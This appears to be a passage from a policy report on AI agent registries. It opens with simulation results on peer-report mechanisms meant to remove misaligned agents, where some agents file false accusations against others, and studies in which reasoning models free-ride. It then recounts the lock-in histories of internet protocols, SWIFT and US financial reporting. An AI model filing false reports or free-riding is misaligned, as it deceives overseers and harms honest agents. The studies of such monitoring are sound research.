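A new agent therefore started with a reputation of two thirds, and its report alone could trigger a check. An agent with three valid and three false reports had a reputation of 5/9, or about 0.56, and needed only one similar agent to back its accusation. It could file many false reports if it mixed in some true ones. "EscRepVote" dealt with this by making each false report count for more than the last. If the first counts as three, the second as six and the third as nine, the same agent's reputation is 5/24, or about 0.21, and it would take four such agents to trigger a check.

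The table gives Ye and Steinhardt's score for how well each mechanism removed misaligned agents while sparing the others. A score of 1 means the mechanism did no better than removing agents at random. The first three columns are for the specially trained agents, and the last gives each mechanism's worst score across all twelve combinations of setting and misaligned agent.

| Mechanism | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Worst of twelve |
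|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any report removes | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

EscRepVote was the most dependable but not always the best. Backfire did very well against agents told to file false reports, because it quickly removed them for doing so. It did badly when honest agents made mistakes, because it removed them too.

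These results suggest that careful design is worthwhile, but they concern how accurately a mechanism enforces a rule, not whether the rule is good. The researchers had chosen only sensible norms. If an operator replaced "do not make deceptive claims" with "do not mention a competitor's lower price", the verifier would check agents against the new text and the reputation formula would stay the same, so better enforcement would more reliably remove agents that honestly mentioned the lower price.

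Weak enforcement can do harm even when the rule is good. If false reports drive out the well-behaved agents, those that remain will be the ones better at accusing others, and newcomers may learn from them how to compete.

### Whether agents share a norm or just comply

Other simulations are less informative about how sanctions affect language model agents. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) simulated simple rule-following agents that shared a resource, and stronger punishment generally helped them last longer when the resource regrew at a moderate rate. But language models may not play such games as people do. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had small models from the Qwen 2.5 family play a public goods game. People usually contribute less as the game goes on, but the models' contributions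 stayed level or rose, and they didn't contribute less in the final round. These models are old and fairly weak, so the result may not apply to current ones.

More capable models are not necessarily more cooperative. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) let agents choose, each round, between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and one whose members could not. Models trained to reason at length were more likely to benefit from the common pot without contributing.

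Agents that cooperate may not share a norm. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) asked agents privately after every round what contribution was typical and what was socially acceptable. By the end, the agents agreed more closely on what was typical than on what was acceptable. Being asked also raised their contributions, so the questions changed what the researchers were trying to measure.

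In the same experiment, agents that contributed little got worse ratings and fewer invitations into groups, but this barely changed how much they gave next time. Discussion within the group had a much larger effect. If agents in real markets respond the same way, revocation may determine which agents take part but do little to improve the behaviour of those that stay.

The fact that 99 per cent of agents obey a rule is therefore weak evidence that their operators approve of it. If people obey a rule only out of fear, they may stop obeying it as soon as the penalty is removed.

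### When the group can vote

Voting lets people remove a bad rule, an option the Melbourne players didn't have. *Give Everybody a Voice!* (Engel and Rockenbach, 2014) reports the nearest test, an experiment in which a group's contributions to its own common pot could harm outsiders who had no part in the decision. Without a vote, the group contributed just as much when this hurt the outsiders as when it didn't. When members voted on a recommended contribution, they contributed less if outsiders would suffer. This is encouraging for customers whom shops turn away, since they too are outsiders to the rule. But voting did not raise contributions that would have helped outsiders, so it only partly corrected the group's disregard for them.

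People have also used votes to limit punishment. In one experiment where contributions were beneficial, no group ever voted to allow punishment of high contributors, while most eventually allowed it for low contributors. In *Public Goods and Voting on Formal Sanction Schemes*, Putterman, Tyran and Kamei let groups vote on how a formal system of fines would work, and most groups soon chose settings that made cooperation profitable. In *Endogenous Choice of Institutional Punishment Mechanisms to Promote Social Cooperation* (Botelho, Harrison and colleagues, 2019), participants played with and without sanctions, then voted on which they wanted in future. A clear majority voted to play without sanctions, even though participants had used them often.

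In most of these experiments, the voters bore the losses from bad rules themselves and saw the results within an hour. A vote among payment networks and large shops would be different if the losses fell on people who had no vote. No published experiment seems to let players vote on the rule in Abbink's harmful game. Such an experiment would be the most direct test of whether a bad norm survives when people can repeal it.

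Rules can also change without a vote. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* notes that new laws sometimes trigger a change in norms, although such laws often follow a shift in public attitudes. *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* found that people with stronger norms adapted more slowly when the risk they faced changed, which is evidence that strong norms delay change but not that they prevent it.

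Language model agents can now write and pass their own rules, though they may be reluctant to punish one another. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compared rules that groups of agents agreed on with rules that an outside program developed by trial and error. The program's rules required agents to spend a token punishing anyone who had contributed less than ten in the previous round. One group of agents set a minimum contribution of 1 per cent of each member's wealth and wrongly assumed it would be enforced automatically.

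In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents that shared a fishery propose laws as short computer programs, which took effect if a majority approved. When fish were plentiful, 75 per cent of communities with laws lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving, compared with 52.5 per cent of those without. That difference is suggestive, but it could be due to chance given how many comparisons Rehm made. When the lake could not feed all five, laws made almost no difference.

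In the shortage, agents often proposed expelling a member so the others could survive, then voted the proposal down. Across all the main games, such proposals passed only 1.6 per cent of the time when the preview shown to voters named the agent to be removed. Rehm then put one law to voters in different forms. It passed 8 per cent of the time when the preview named an agent that would be removed immediately, and 55 per cent when the removal would happen only in a future crisis. The gap remained when voters were shown the full program.

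Communities could also survive the shortage without expelling anyone. When Rehm gave them a reserve of 100 units, survival rose from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent, and in ten of the eleven successful runs all five agents remained at the end. These agents had voted to share the reserve and rarely proposed expelling anyone.

A law that sets out when a register may revoke an agent would be much more like Rehm's deferred removal than the immediate one, because nobody could yet say whose agent it would cut off. If people vote in the same way, such a law might pass easily and meet serious opposition only when the first revocations showed whose agents were affected.

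## How hard internet protocols have been to change

In Rehm's simulations, a law took effect as soon as a majority of agents approved it. Internet protocols can't be changed that way because they run on equipment that belongs to tens of thousands of separate networks, and each owner decides when to update. People have still tried to add values that the early designers left out or ranked low. Four of these efforts give some idea of how hard late revision is and who is harmed in the meantime.

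### Accountability in last place

Clark (1988), in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, listed what the internet's early designers wanted from it beyond the basic aim of connecting existing networks. The goals appear in order of importance:

1. Communication continues when networks or gateways fail.
2. The internet supports several types of service.
3. It accommodates a variety of networks.
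4. Different organisations can manage their own parts of it.
5. It is cost-effective.
6. Attaching a new computer takes little effort.
7. Somebody can account for the resources that people use.

David Clark, who later co-wrote the paper on "tussle", had led the design work from 1981. The US Department of Defense was paying for the project, and an army at war cares more about keeping its network running than about tracking who used how much of it. Clark wrote that a network built mainly for commerce would clearly have reversed the order of these two goals on the list.

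Accountability here had a narrow meaning, closer to metering than to catching fraudsters. But in comments he added in 2013, Clark wrote that the design left most of the work to the computers at the edges of the network and had few ways to discipline one that misbehaved. He was also somewhat surprised that the 1988 paper never used the word "security".

Email relied on the same trust. The 1982 standard for sending it let people write any return address, as they can on an envelope. By about 2009, security companies estimated that nearly nine in ten emails were spam. The economists Justin Rao and David Reiley estimated in 2012 that spam cost Americans almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Forged addresses also made it easy to impersonate a bank. But weak identification let people ask for medical advice or write to a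 newspaper without giving a name.

Clark's ranking did not force any of this, since engineers could have built an email system with verified senders on top of the same network. They eventually did something close to that, publishing three methods between 2006 and 2012 (SPF, DKIM and DMARC) that help a receiving server check whether a message comes from the domain it names. Many senders ignored them until February 2024, 42 years after the original standard, when Google and Yahoo began requiring all three from anyone who sends their users mail in bulk. In the meantime the large mail companies had built their own filters, and a person who runs her own mail server now depends on their judgement and often gets no explanation when they reject her messages.

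Supporters of early building can point out that victims suffered for decades while others tried to add what the designers had left out. Clark mentioned proposals to add signed source addresses to the network itself, and said none seemed to have caught on. Those who fear early lock-in can use the same facts, because priorities that suited a military network still shaped one that billions of civilians came to use.

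An early accountability system would not necessarily have been a good one. By Clark's own account, the designers did not know how to think about the problem. An identity scheme from 1982 would have served a small community of researchers and soldiers, and might well not have allowed anonymous speech. It could also have slowed the internet's growth. France's Minitel network, which opened to the public in the 1980s, charged people for its services through their telephone bills. It was popular and much more accountable than the internet, but it remained largely a French system and closed in 2012.

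### Routing without proof

Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to tell their neighbours which internet addresses they can reach, and the neighbours pass this on. The protocol doesn't check whether a network has any right to announce an address, as *Beyond the Next Hop* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains. If two announcements overlap, routers follow the more specific one.

On 24 February 2008, this let a local act of censorship take YouTube offline in much of the world. According to Seltzer (2008), in *Pakistan Drops the BGP Bomb*, Pakistan's government had ordered Pakistan Telecom to block a single video. RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking*, an analysis by the registry for internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, reconstructs what followed (times are UTC):

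- 18:47: Pakistan Telecom announced that it could reach 256 addresses, which lay within a block of 1,024 that YouTube was announcing. Its supplier PCCW Global passed the claim on. Within two minutes the false route had spread about as far as it ever would.
- 20:07: YouTube announced the same 256 addresses, which won back only some of its traffic.
- 20:18: YouTube announced the two halves of that block separately. Routers that received these more specific routes sent their traffic back to YouTube.
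- 21:01: PCCW withdrew Pakistan Telecom's announcements, two hours and 14 minutes after the first one.

Agent registries could make a similar mistake if they copied each other's revocations automatically. One government's ban on an agent would then apply everywhere, even in countries that disagreed with it.

The IETF standardised a remedy, the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), in 2012. First, the holder of some addresses signs a record that says which network may announce them. Second, other networks check announcements against these records and reject those that conflict. *Towards a Rigorous Methodology for Measuring Adoption of RPKI Route Validation* (2017) described adoption of the second step as negligible, going by operators' gossip. *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory, 2024) reported that on 1 May 2024 signed records covered a majority of routes in IPv4, the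 older addressing system, for the first time. The table gives figures for 2026 from two reports by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry, *Routing security in APAC* (2026) and *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026), and from Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026).

| Measure | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Routes that match a signed record, March | 60.3% | APNIC |
| Routes with no signed record, March | 37.7% | APNIC |
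| Routes that conflict with a record, March | 2.0% | APNIC |
| Routes with a signed record, 29 June | 67.4% | Ipregistry |
| Networks with full protection | 12.3% | Ipregistry |
| Networks that don't check at all | 36.2% | Ipregistry |
| Networks that list their approved suppliers, early 2026 | about 0.5% | APNIC |

### Why going first pays so little

Suppose a network rejects a false route only if the victim has signed a record of its addresses and the network checks routes against such records. If one network in ten has taken each step, independently of the other, a false route fails in 1 case in 100. If six in ten have, it fails in 36 cases in 100. A network that signs when a tenth of the others check therefore gains a sixth as much protection, for the same work, as one that signs when six tenths check.

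Checking is also risky. Tian and colleagues note that many routes that fail the check come from honest mistakes or legitimate business arrangements. A network that rejects them cuts its customers off from real websites, and those customers will probably complain to the network rather than to whoever filed the wrong record. According to APNIC, operators tend to sign first because signing carries little risk, and put off checking because they fear dropping legitimate traffic.

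A network that checks routes and rejects a false one may still hand its traffic to a neighbour that accepted it. Tian and colleagues used 169.5 million measurements of traffic paths from April to July 2026 to study where traffic went after that first handover. When a legitimate alternative existed, fewer than 10 per cent of the measured paths led only toward the network that had failed the check, compared with about a quarter when there was no alternative.

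*BGP Security in Partial Deployment* (2013) studied a more ambitious scheme that would secure the whole path. In its simulations, the 13 largest networks and the small networks that depend on them, together about a fifth of the internet, adopted the scheme. Security hardly improved when operators ranked it below other concerns, such as cost, in choosing routes. Most of the traffic that stayed on a secure route during an attack would have reached the right place without the scheme.

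Origin checks have worked better than this suggests, because a large network that rejects a false route also keeps it from the smaller networks behind it. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that routes which fail the check now rarely reach more than a third of the internet. It also describes an unusually fast change in China, where signed records covered 4 per cent of routes in April 2026 and 81 per cent by July. One national registry published most of the records, much as a cartel organised the southern railways' change of gauge. But the signed records do not show whether Chinese networks check other networks' routes.

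People disagree about what is still holding adoption back. *Are We Actually There?* (Shulman, Vogel and Waidner, 2026) notes that a 2024 White House plan blamed a lack of understanding and priority. The 2017 paper on measuring adoption pointed to a lack of economic incentives. *ru-RPKI-ready* (Gouda, Fontugne and Testart, 2025) found that network owners could sign 47 per cent of unsigned IPv4 address blocks with minimal technical effort, so engineering is not the main obstacle for those blocks. Some cloud companies now require customers to sign, which gives those customers a direct incentive.

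The delay has harmed people. Gouda and colleagues note that attackers have used false routes to steal cryptocurrency. The remedy is also incomplete. Ipregistry's *A 33-Hour BGP Hijack Passed RPKI, Fooled Let's Encrypt, and Shipped Malware* (2026) describes how, at the end of August 2026, an attacker took over addresses belonging to Hetzner, a German hosting company, and distributed a malicious software update. The attacker wrote Hetzner's network number at the end of the false path, the part that the check covers. A newer method would compare each step in the path with the owner's list of approved suppliers, but hardly any networks have published one. APNIC's *Beyond origin validation* (2026) points out that as origin checks spread, attackers gain relatively more from methods nobody checks for.

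Routing is good evidence for lock-in because change was slow even though hardly anybody defends false routes. It took 16 years from the YouTube incident to sign half of the main routing table. Routing also shows that slow change can become much faster once a registry or a large customer pushes for it.

### The directory of domain owners

The closest precedent for a public register of agents is WHOIS, the directory of who is responsible for each internet domain name. *Who's Behind That Domain Name?*, by ICANN (2025), the organisation that coordinates domain names, traces WHOIS to ARPANET, the internet's predecessor. Researchers on ARPANET kept a list of each other's telephone numbers and addresses so that they could call somebody when a machine failed. In 1982 they put the list in a central database. The protocol for searching it treated all the data as public, so it could not give some users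 access to more data than others.

That suited colleagues who mostly trusted each other. But from 1999, ICANN's contracts required registrars, the companies that sell domain names, to publish their customers' names and postal addresses. Police used the directory to trace fraudsters, trademark owners used it to find people who had registered their brand names, and spammers collected addresses from it. A woman with a website about leaving a violent husband had to publish her address, enter a false one, or pay a company to list its details instead of hers.

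In 2003, European data protection authorities objected to the rules requiring publication of domain owners' contact details. In October 2007, after years of discussion, the council that makes ICANN's domain name policy voted down a plan to let owners list an intermediary's contact details instead of their own. It also rejected a motion to end the publication rules. Trademark owners had votes on the council and opposed losing access to the information. In 2014 an expert group recommended closing the public directory and giving access to people who identified themselves and stated a purpose, but ICANN did not carry out that plan either.

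The EU's General Data Protection Regulation finally forced a change. It applied from 25 May 2018 and allowed fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. ICANN adopted emergency rules eight days before the deadline. Registrars then hid most personal details from public view, and many did so for customers everywhere because that was easier than working out whom the law covered. ICANN still wanted registrars to collect the data, and on 25 May it sued a German registrar that planned to collect less. A court in Bonn refused to order the registrar to comply.

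The old protocol could not distinguish police, security researchers, journalists and trademark lawyers from spammers, so registrars hid the data and all of them lost instant access. An investigator looking into a fake bank now had to ask each registrar separately and might get no answer. It is hard to say how much fraud resulted, because surveys of investigators measured their difficulties and not the crimes they failed to stop.

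Those who had lost access tried several ways to get it back:

- Some bought old copies of the directory from companies that had been collecting its records for years. No later privacy rule could recall every copy.
- Facebook sued registrars over lookalike domain names, after complaining that they would not reveal who owned them.
- Security companies and trademark owners lobbied for new laws. An EU directive of 2022 tells registrars to verify their customers' details and to answer legitimate requests for them within 72 hours.
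- Within ICANN, they helped design a central system for requests. ICANN's staff estimated that it would cost $20–27 million to build and $14–107 million a year to run. ICANN opened a much simpler trial service in November 2023.

A replacement for WHOIS was already available when the EU's law took effect. Engineers had published the Registration Data Access Protocol (RDAP), which can show different data to different people, in March 2015. Mondaq's *From WhoIs to RDAP* notes that the law made WHOIS's lack of access levels more of a problem. RDAP had offered such levels for three years by then, but they were of little use until the law forced a decision, because ICANN's members could not agree on who should have which level. RDAP became the official source for most domain names on 28 January 2025, as ICANN (2025) announced in *Launching RDAP; Sunsetting WHOIS*.

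This history supports the warning that people who benefit from a system will defend it. Between 2003 and 2018, the objections to the directory were well known and the engineering needed to change it was fairly easy, but those who relied on it could block each proposal. The history also shows that an outside law can break such a deadlock, though the result was crude. A register of AI agents that published an address for court papers could become just as hard to change if fraud departments, advertisers and police came to rely on it.

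### Encryption as a late addition

Encryption spread much faster, beginning with the IETF's refusal to build wiretapping into its standards. In 1999, engineers working on a standard for internet telephone systems asked whether it should support wiretapping, as many countries required of ordinary telephone companies. The IETF invited anyone to comment. In its invitation, *The IETF's position on technology to support legal intercept*, it asked whether refusing would leave the job to others, who might do it less securely. Nearly 500 people joined a mailing list, and 29 spoke at a meeting in Washington. A Wired report quoted in ICIR's *Papers on the history of interactions* called the discussion "a grim debate". In a show of hands, few people strongly supported adding the features and many opposed them, but a sizable share abstained.

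The IETF (2000) said in *IETF Policy on Wiretapping* that it would not consider wiretapping requirements when it wrote standards. It argued that an international body was the wrong place to design for laws that differ between countries. It also argued that a backdoor makes a system more complex and therefore less secure, even when nobody uses it, and that police could already intercept unencrypted traffic with existing tools.

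The IETF declined to say whether wiretapping was right or wrong, but its decision was still a value choice in this report's sense because it put callers' security ahead of police convenience. The IETF also warned that people tend to use effective tools for purposes their designers didn't intend. This happened in Greece in 2004 and 2005, when intruders used the interception functions in Vodafone Greece's equipment to listen to about 100 mobile phones, including the prime minister's.

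Interception went ahead outside the IETF. Cisco, which makes network equipment, published its own design in 2004. The IETF released the document with a note explaining why it left such designs to individual companies instead of including them in its standards.

Most web traffic remained easy to read for another decade. Browsers had been able to encrypt connections since the mid-1990s, but websites mainly used encryption for passwords and payments. In June 2013, newspapers began to publish documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, about the mass collection of internet traffic. The IETF discussed them at its November meeting, and by May 2014 it had set out a formal position in *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014). Robachevsky (2014), in *IETF Issues RFC 7258 Declaring That Pervasive Monitoring Is An Attack*, linked this position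 directly to the previous year's disclosures.

"Attack" was a technical term here for defeating the intentions of people who are communicating, without their agreement. Farrell and Tschofenig argued that motive makes no difference to the design, because a protocol can't keep out criminals while letting in a well-meaning government that uses the same methods. They required anyone who wrote a standard to have a good answer if colleagues asked how it dealt with mass surveillance, but they didn't ban particular features. This created a norm among engineers, who would likely face embarrassment and delay if they ignored it.

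Firefox, a web browser, loaded under a third of pages over encrypted connections at the start of 2014, about 58 per cent in June 2017 and 81 per cent in February 2020. The IETF's declaration was not the only cause of this increase. Google began to favour encrypted sites slightly in its search results in 2014. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service, started to give websites free certificates in December 2015, which removed a cost and much of the work. In July 2018 Google's Chrome browser began to label every unencrypted site "Not secure".

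Encryption made it harder for schools and employers to filter what passed through their networks, and criminals could encrypt their sites too. Some banks wanted the newest encryption standard to keep an older method that let them monitor their own traffic. The IETF declined, and a European standards body published a variant that allowed the monitoring. Even with encryption, an observer can often see which site a person visits, and the site can read everything she sends it.

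### Why encryption moved faster

| Case | Who paid for the delay | Who gained from the old arrangement | What triggered change | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability in email | Recipients and impersonated businesses | Spammers, and people who needed anonymity | A requirement by two large mail companies | 42 years from the 1982 standard |
| Secure routing | Owners and users of hijacked sites | Networks that avoided the cost of checking | Filtering by large networks and demands from cloud companies | 12 years from the standard to half of IPv4 routes signed, with checking still incomplete |
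| Privacy in WHOIS | Domain owners | Police, trademark owners, researchers and spammers | An EU law with large fines | 15 years from the 2003 objection |
| Encryption | Anyone whose traffic others could read | Intelligence agencies and networks that inspected traffic | Snowden's documents, free certificates and browser warnings | Under four years from the documents to half of pages |

The times in these rows are not strictly comparable because each is measured from a different kind of event. If the time for encryption were measured from when browsers first offered it, the last entry would be about 22 years.

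Two differences seem to explain most of encryption's rapid spread after 2013. First, a website could adopt it alone and protect its visitors the same day, because their browsers already supported it, whereas a network that signed its routes had to wait for others to check them. Second, intelligence agencies that opposed encryption could not stop a website from installing a certificate, whereas trademark owners who opposed changes to WHOIS could vote on them.

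In most of the cases, a few powerful organisations also sped up the change for their own reasons. Google and Yahoo wanted less spam and could set terms for bulk senders. Browser makers wanted more encryption and could embarrass websites that didn't use it. None of them had a comparable reason to protect domain owners, so that change didn't happen until a legislature acted.

Changes to agent systems would probably vary in difficulty in the same way. A shop could stop recording customers' names without asking anyone, but it would need a payment network's consent if the network required the name in every order. A credential format that already allowed anonymous proofs would give reformers a head start, even if no shop had used them. Browsers' ability to encrypt most pages, long unused, gave reformers a similar head start in 2013.

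## How payment networks and identity numbers gained new uses

Browsers supported encryption long before most websites used it, and that support later helped people who wanted privacy. An existing capability can just as easily serve aims its builders never considered. An enforcement system might therefore have a lasting effect even if all its original rules are replaced, because the power to watch people and cut them off could remain available to whoever wants to use it.

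### A neutral utility near Brussels

SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, carries messages between banks but doesn't hold or move money. Suppose a Belgian furniture shop owes a Japanese workshop €5,000. The shop's bank uses SWIFT to tell the workshop's bank whom to pay, how much, and which account to charge. The banks then settle through accounts they hold with each other or with a third bank. Without SWIFT they could send the same instructions by telephone or email, but more slowly and with more risk of forgery.

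Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, trace how SWIFT, a messaging network for banks, became a tool of foreign policy. In the early 1970s the First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, built its own messaging system and hoped to sell it to other banks. Its competitors didn't want to depend on a rival's system, so a group of European and American banks founded SWIFT as a cooperative in 1973. They put the headquarters near Brussels to avoid choosing between New York and London. By 2016 the network served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries.

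A decision meant to make SWIFT fairer also made it more powerful. SWIFT had refused to admit La Poste, the French postal service, which also ran a bank. In 1997 the European Commission concluded that SWIFT had a monopoly and had to open its membership. Still more institutions then joined and came to rely on it, so any later exclusion could do more harm.

In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that fights money laundering, asked for access to SWIFT's records. SWIFT refused, saying that it was a carrier like a telephone company and that investigators should ask the banks. It held this position until the US Treasury subpoenaed the records after the attacks of 11 September 2001. SWIFT could not easily resist because it kept a complete copy of its data in Virginia. The searches remained secret until *The New York Times* revealed them in June 2006.

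SWIFT then reorganised its storage so that, from the end of 2009, messages within Europe stayed in European data centres, beyond the reach of American subpoenas. The United States now needed Europe's agreement to get them. The European Parliament rejected a first deal in February 2010 and approved a revised one that July. The agreement allows searches only for counter-terrorism, and it requires Europol (the EU's police agency) to check each American request and the Treasury to delete unused data after five years. In 2011 Europol's data protection supervisors reported that the requests were too vague to check properly and that Europol had approved them all. After an initial five-year term, the agreement renews annually unless one side objects. Europeans who opposed the secret programme won some legal limits on the searches, but in exchange the agreement gave the searches a firmer legal basis.

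The EU and the United States later used SWIFT to exclude Iranian banks. In January 2012 an American campaign group accused SWIFT of helping Iran to pay for its nuclear programme. A US Senate committee backed sanctions on SWIFT, and in March the EU banned it from serving listed Iranian banks. SWIFT's chief executive called disconnecting them "extraordinary and unprecedented". Most of the banks returned in 2016 under the agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. In 2018 the United States left that agreement and threatened SWIFT again, and SWIFT removed key Iranian banks even though the EU wanted them to stay.

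About a week after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, EU governments ordered the removal of seven Russian banks from SWIFT. They added three more in June, including Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. The EU had first ordered such an exclusion to punish Iran for its nuclear programme, and it used much the same kind of order on the same network to punish Russia for the invasion.

### How a central position becomes a weapon

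Farrell and Newman argue that SWIFT is an example of a general pattern. Increasing returns of the kind Arthur described leave a network with a few hubs that nearly everyone has to go through. The businesses that build a hub are usually looking for efficiency or profit, but a government with authority over it can gain two kinds of power:

- The panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every cell, is the ability to learn what others are doing from the information that passes through the hub.
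- The chokepoint effect is the ability to cut others off from the hub, or to threaten to.

In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) summarises weaponized interdependence as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others in it.

A government with access to a hub also needs laws and agencies that let it use the hub, and its own political commitments may restrain it. Farrell and Newman contrast SWIFT with the internet, where American companies hold many of the central positions. The United States could obtain data from those companies, but it largely refrained from using them to cut off other countries. It had promoted an open internet abroad and had few legal means of ordering such exclusions. This gives some reason to hope that law can restrain a powerful system, although the example covers only one government at one time.

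Farrell and Newman call their two histories a "plausibility probe", a first check on whether a theory deserves further testing, so the histories don't show how often states use hubs as weapons. The Iranian case also suggests that shared control is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Farrell and Newman thought that in 2012 the United States would have struggled to exclude Iran against united European opposition, but six years later it managed to do so.

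Some countries have tried to build alternatives to the dominant payment channels. Russia began building its own messaging system in 2014, after threats to disconnect it from SWIFT. France, Germany and Britain set up a company called INSTEX in January 2019 to support trade with Iran outside the usual channels, but it completed only one known transaction before they closed it in 2023. Three of Europe's largest economies couldn't make an alternative work, so a small AI agent company that loses its place in a dominant registry is unlikely to do better.

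### Ten thousand dollars since 1972

American banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. The Treasury set that threshold in 1972 under the Bank Secrecy Act, a 1970 law against financial crime, and has never adjusted it for inflation. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), the equivalent in 2023 was about $72,880. Inflation has therefore extended the rule to transactions worth much less in real terms, without anyone deciding that banks should report them.

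The legal case for the rule has also weakened. Anthony (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, told Congress that the reporting system as a whole lacks oversight. In a separate comment letter, Anthony noted that the Supreme Court accepted the $10,000 threshold in the 1970s, when that sum would buy two Corvettes, because it was "abnormally large".

The reporting threshold stayed the same, but later laws and regulations extended the rules to more kinds of business, and from 1987 banks had to add up a customer's separate transactions when applying the threshold. The form now has 57 fields. Banks filed 12.9 million reports in fiscal year 2002 and 20.9 million in 2023. GAO calculated that doubling the threshold would have cut the 2023 total by 65 per cent, and that adjusting it fully for inflation would have cut filings by at least 90 per cent in every year since 2014.

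In GAO's survey, an estimated 91 per cent of law enforcement agencies with direct access to the reports called them important to their work, and 76 per cent thought a higher threshold would hurt their ability to fight crime. Yet in 2023 agencies opened fewer than 3 per cent of the reports filed over the previous ten years. An estimated 64 per cent of agencies could have worked about as efficiently from suspicious activity reports, which banks file when something looks wrong. The share opened somewhat understates the rule's value, because criminals who split up their cash to stay under $10,000 often expose themselves by doing so, and the reporting requirement can have that effect even if nobody reads the reports.

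GAO calculated from Treasury estimates that each cash report costs about $3.40 to file, but banks that disputed this gave figures from $10 to $81. At those rates, the reports filed in 2023 cost between $71 million and $1.7 billion. A group of House Republicans put the cost of complying with the whole Bank Secrecy Act at $59 billion, according to the law firm Orrick (2026), but most of that is unrelated to cash reports.

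Few people would have to agree to change this number. The Treasury set it by regulation and could raise it the same way, without the mass coordination that a new railway gauge or ID format requires. A 2020 law required the Treasury to review the threshold by January 2022, but the Treasury missed the deadline. All four of GAO's recommendations, including one to reduce the number of unused reports, remain open. A House bill from March 2025 would raise the threshold to $30,000 (BillTrack50). A Senate bill from October 2025 would do the same and also adjust the threshold for inflation every five years (congress.wiki, *Streamline Act*).

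In July 2026, lawmakers from both parties pressed the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) to act. Its director replied that officials might raise the threshold, though they had left it out of a related proposal, according to Roland's *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (2026). By September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was considering higher thresholds that would account for how long a bank had known its customer, PYMNTS reported in *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

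Lowering the threshold has been much quicker. In 2025 FinCEN ordered money services businesses, such as cheque cashers, in certain areas near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200. In September 2025 it replaced that order with one that starts at $1,000 (PolicyRisk, *Border Bucks Beware*). The orders are temporary, but FinCEN renewed the second one in March 2026, and the $1,000 rule still applied to parts of Texas and New Mexico in September 2026 (Blankenship, 2026, *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*).

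Blame probably explains some of the difference. Nobody is likely to lose a job over 20 million reports that hardly anyone reads, but if an official raises the threshold and a terrorist then withdraws $15,000 unreported, newspapers can blame that official by name.

The system's purposes have also widened. Congress was mainly concerned with tax evasion and organised crime in 1970, and it added terrorism after 2001. In June 2026 the Treasury expanded its guidance to help banks spot activity linked to illegal immigration and share customer information faster, according to US News' *US widens bank reporting rules tied to immigration efforts*.

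### Customers whom no rule excludes

Banks also exclude customers when no law requires it. Suppose a bank has accounts for a thousand shops that send migrants' money home. Each account earns the bank $2,000 a year, and checking its transactions costs $1,500. One of the shops is laundering money, and the bank will pay a $1 million penalty that year for missing it. The penalty averages $1,000 per shop, so the bank loses an average of $500 on each account. If it can't tell which shop is laundering money, it will close all thousand accounts, including those of the 999 shops that did nothing wrong.

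Banks call closing accounts to avoid risk "de-risking". In 2013 Barclays told about 250 money transfer companies that it would close their accounts. One was Dahabshiil, which many Somalis abroad used to support their families, and it had to go to court to win more time. In a 2018 report, GAO estimated from a survey that 80 per cent of banks near the Mexican border had closed accounts because of money laundering risk. A 2017 study for the Charity & Security Network found that two thirds of American non-profits working abroad had difficulties with banks, although delayed transfers were far more common than closed accounts.

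The rules didn't cause all of the closures. Some of the customers were breaking the law, and the Treasury's 2023 strategy on de-risking named profitability as the main factor in banks' decisions. But the rules affect profitability, since a small account that needs a lot of checking is rarely worth keeping.

Shops could easily treat agents the same way. Some of the registration proposals would make a shop share liability for dealing with a bad agent, and the shop's cheapest policy may then be to refuse every agent from a small developer. The developer would have no revocation to appeal, because its credential would still be valid.

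### Not for identification

The US government began issuing Social Security numbers in November 1936 to track workers' earnings so that it could calculate their pensions. Other users soon found it convenient that nearly every worker had a number.

- In 1943 President Franklin Roosevelt ordered federal agencies to use the number whenever they set up a new system of records on individuals.
- In 1961 Congress authorised its use for taxes.
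- In 1969 the Army and Air Force adopted it in place of their own service numbers.
- In 1970 the Bank Secrecy Act required banks to collect it from customers. Cash reports still include a taxpayer number, which for most people is the same one.
- In 1976 Congress allowed states to use it for taxes, welfare, driving licences and vehicle registration.

From 1946 to 1972, new Social Security cards carried the words "not for identification". The warning was not legally binding, and agencies and companies used the number to identify people anyway.

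Each new user of the Social Security number had a sensible reason. Creating a separate number for every taxpayer would have cost a lot, while using the existing one cost almost nothing and made it easy to match records. But it also made cardholders' records easier to link and their identities easier to steal. Many companies also began to accept the number as proof of identity, even though thousands of clerks and databases had it. In 2017 thieves took the records of about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax, most of them with Social Security numbers. The government rarely issues new numbers, so victims usually can't replace a stolen one as they would a password.

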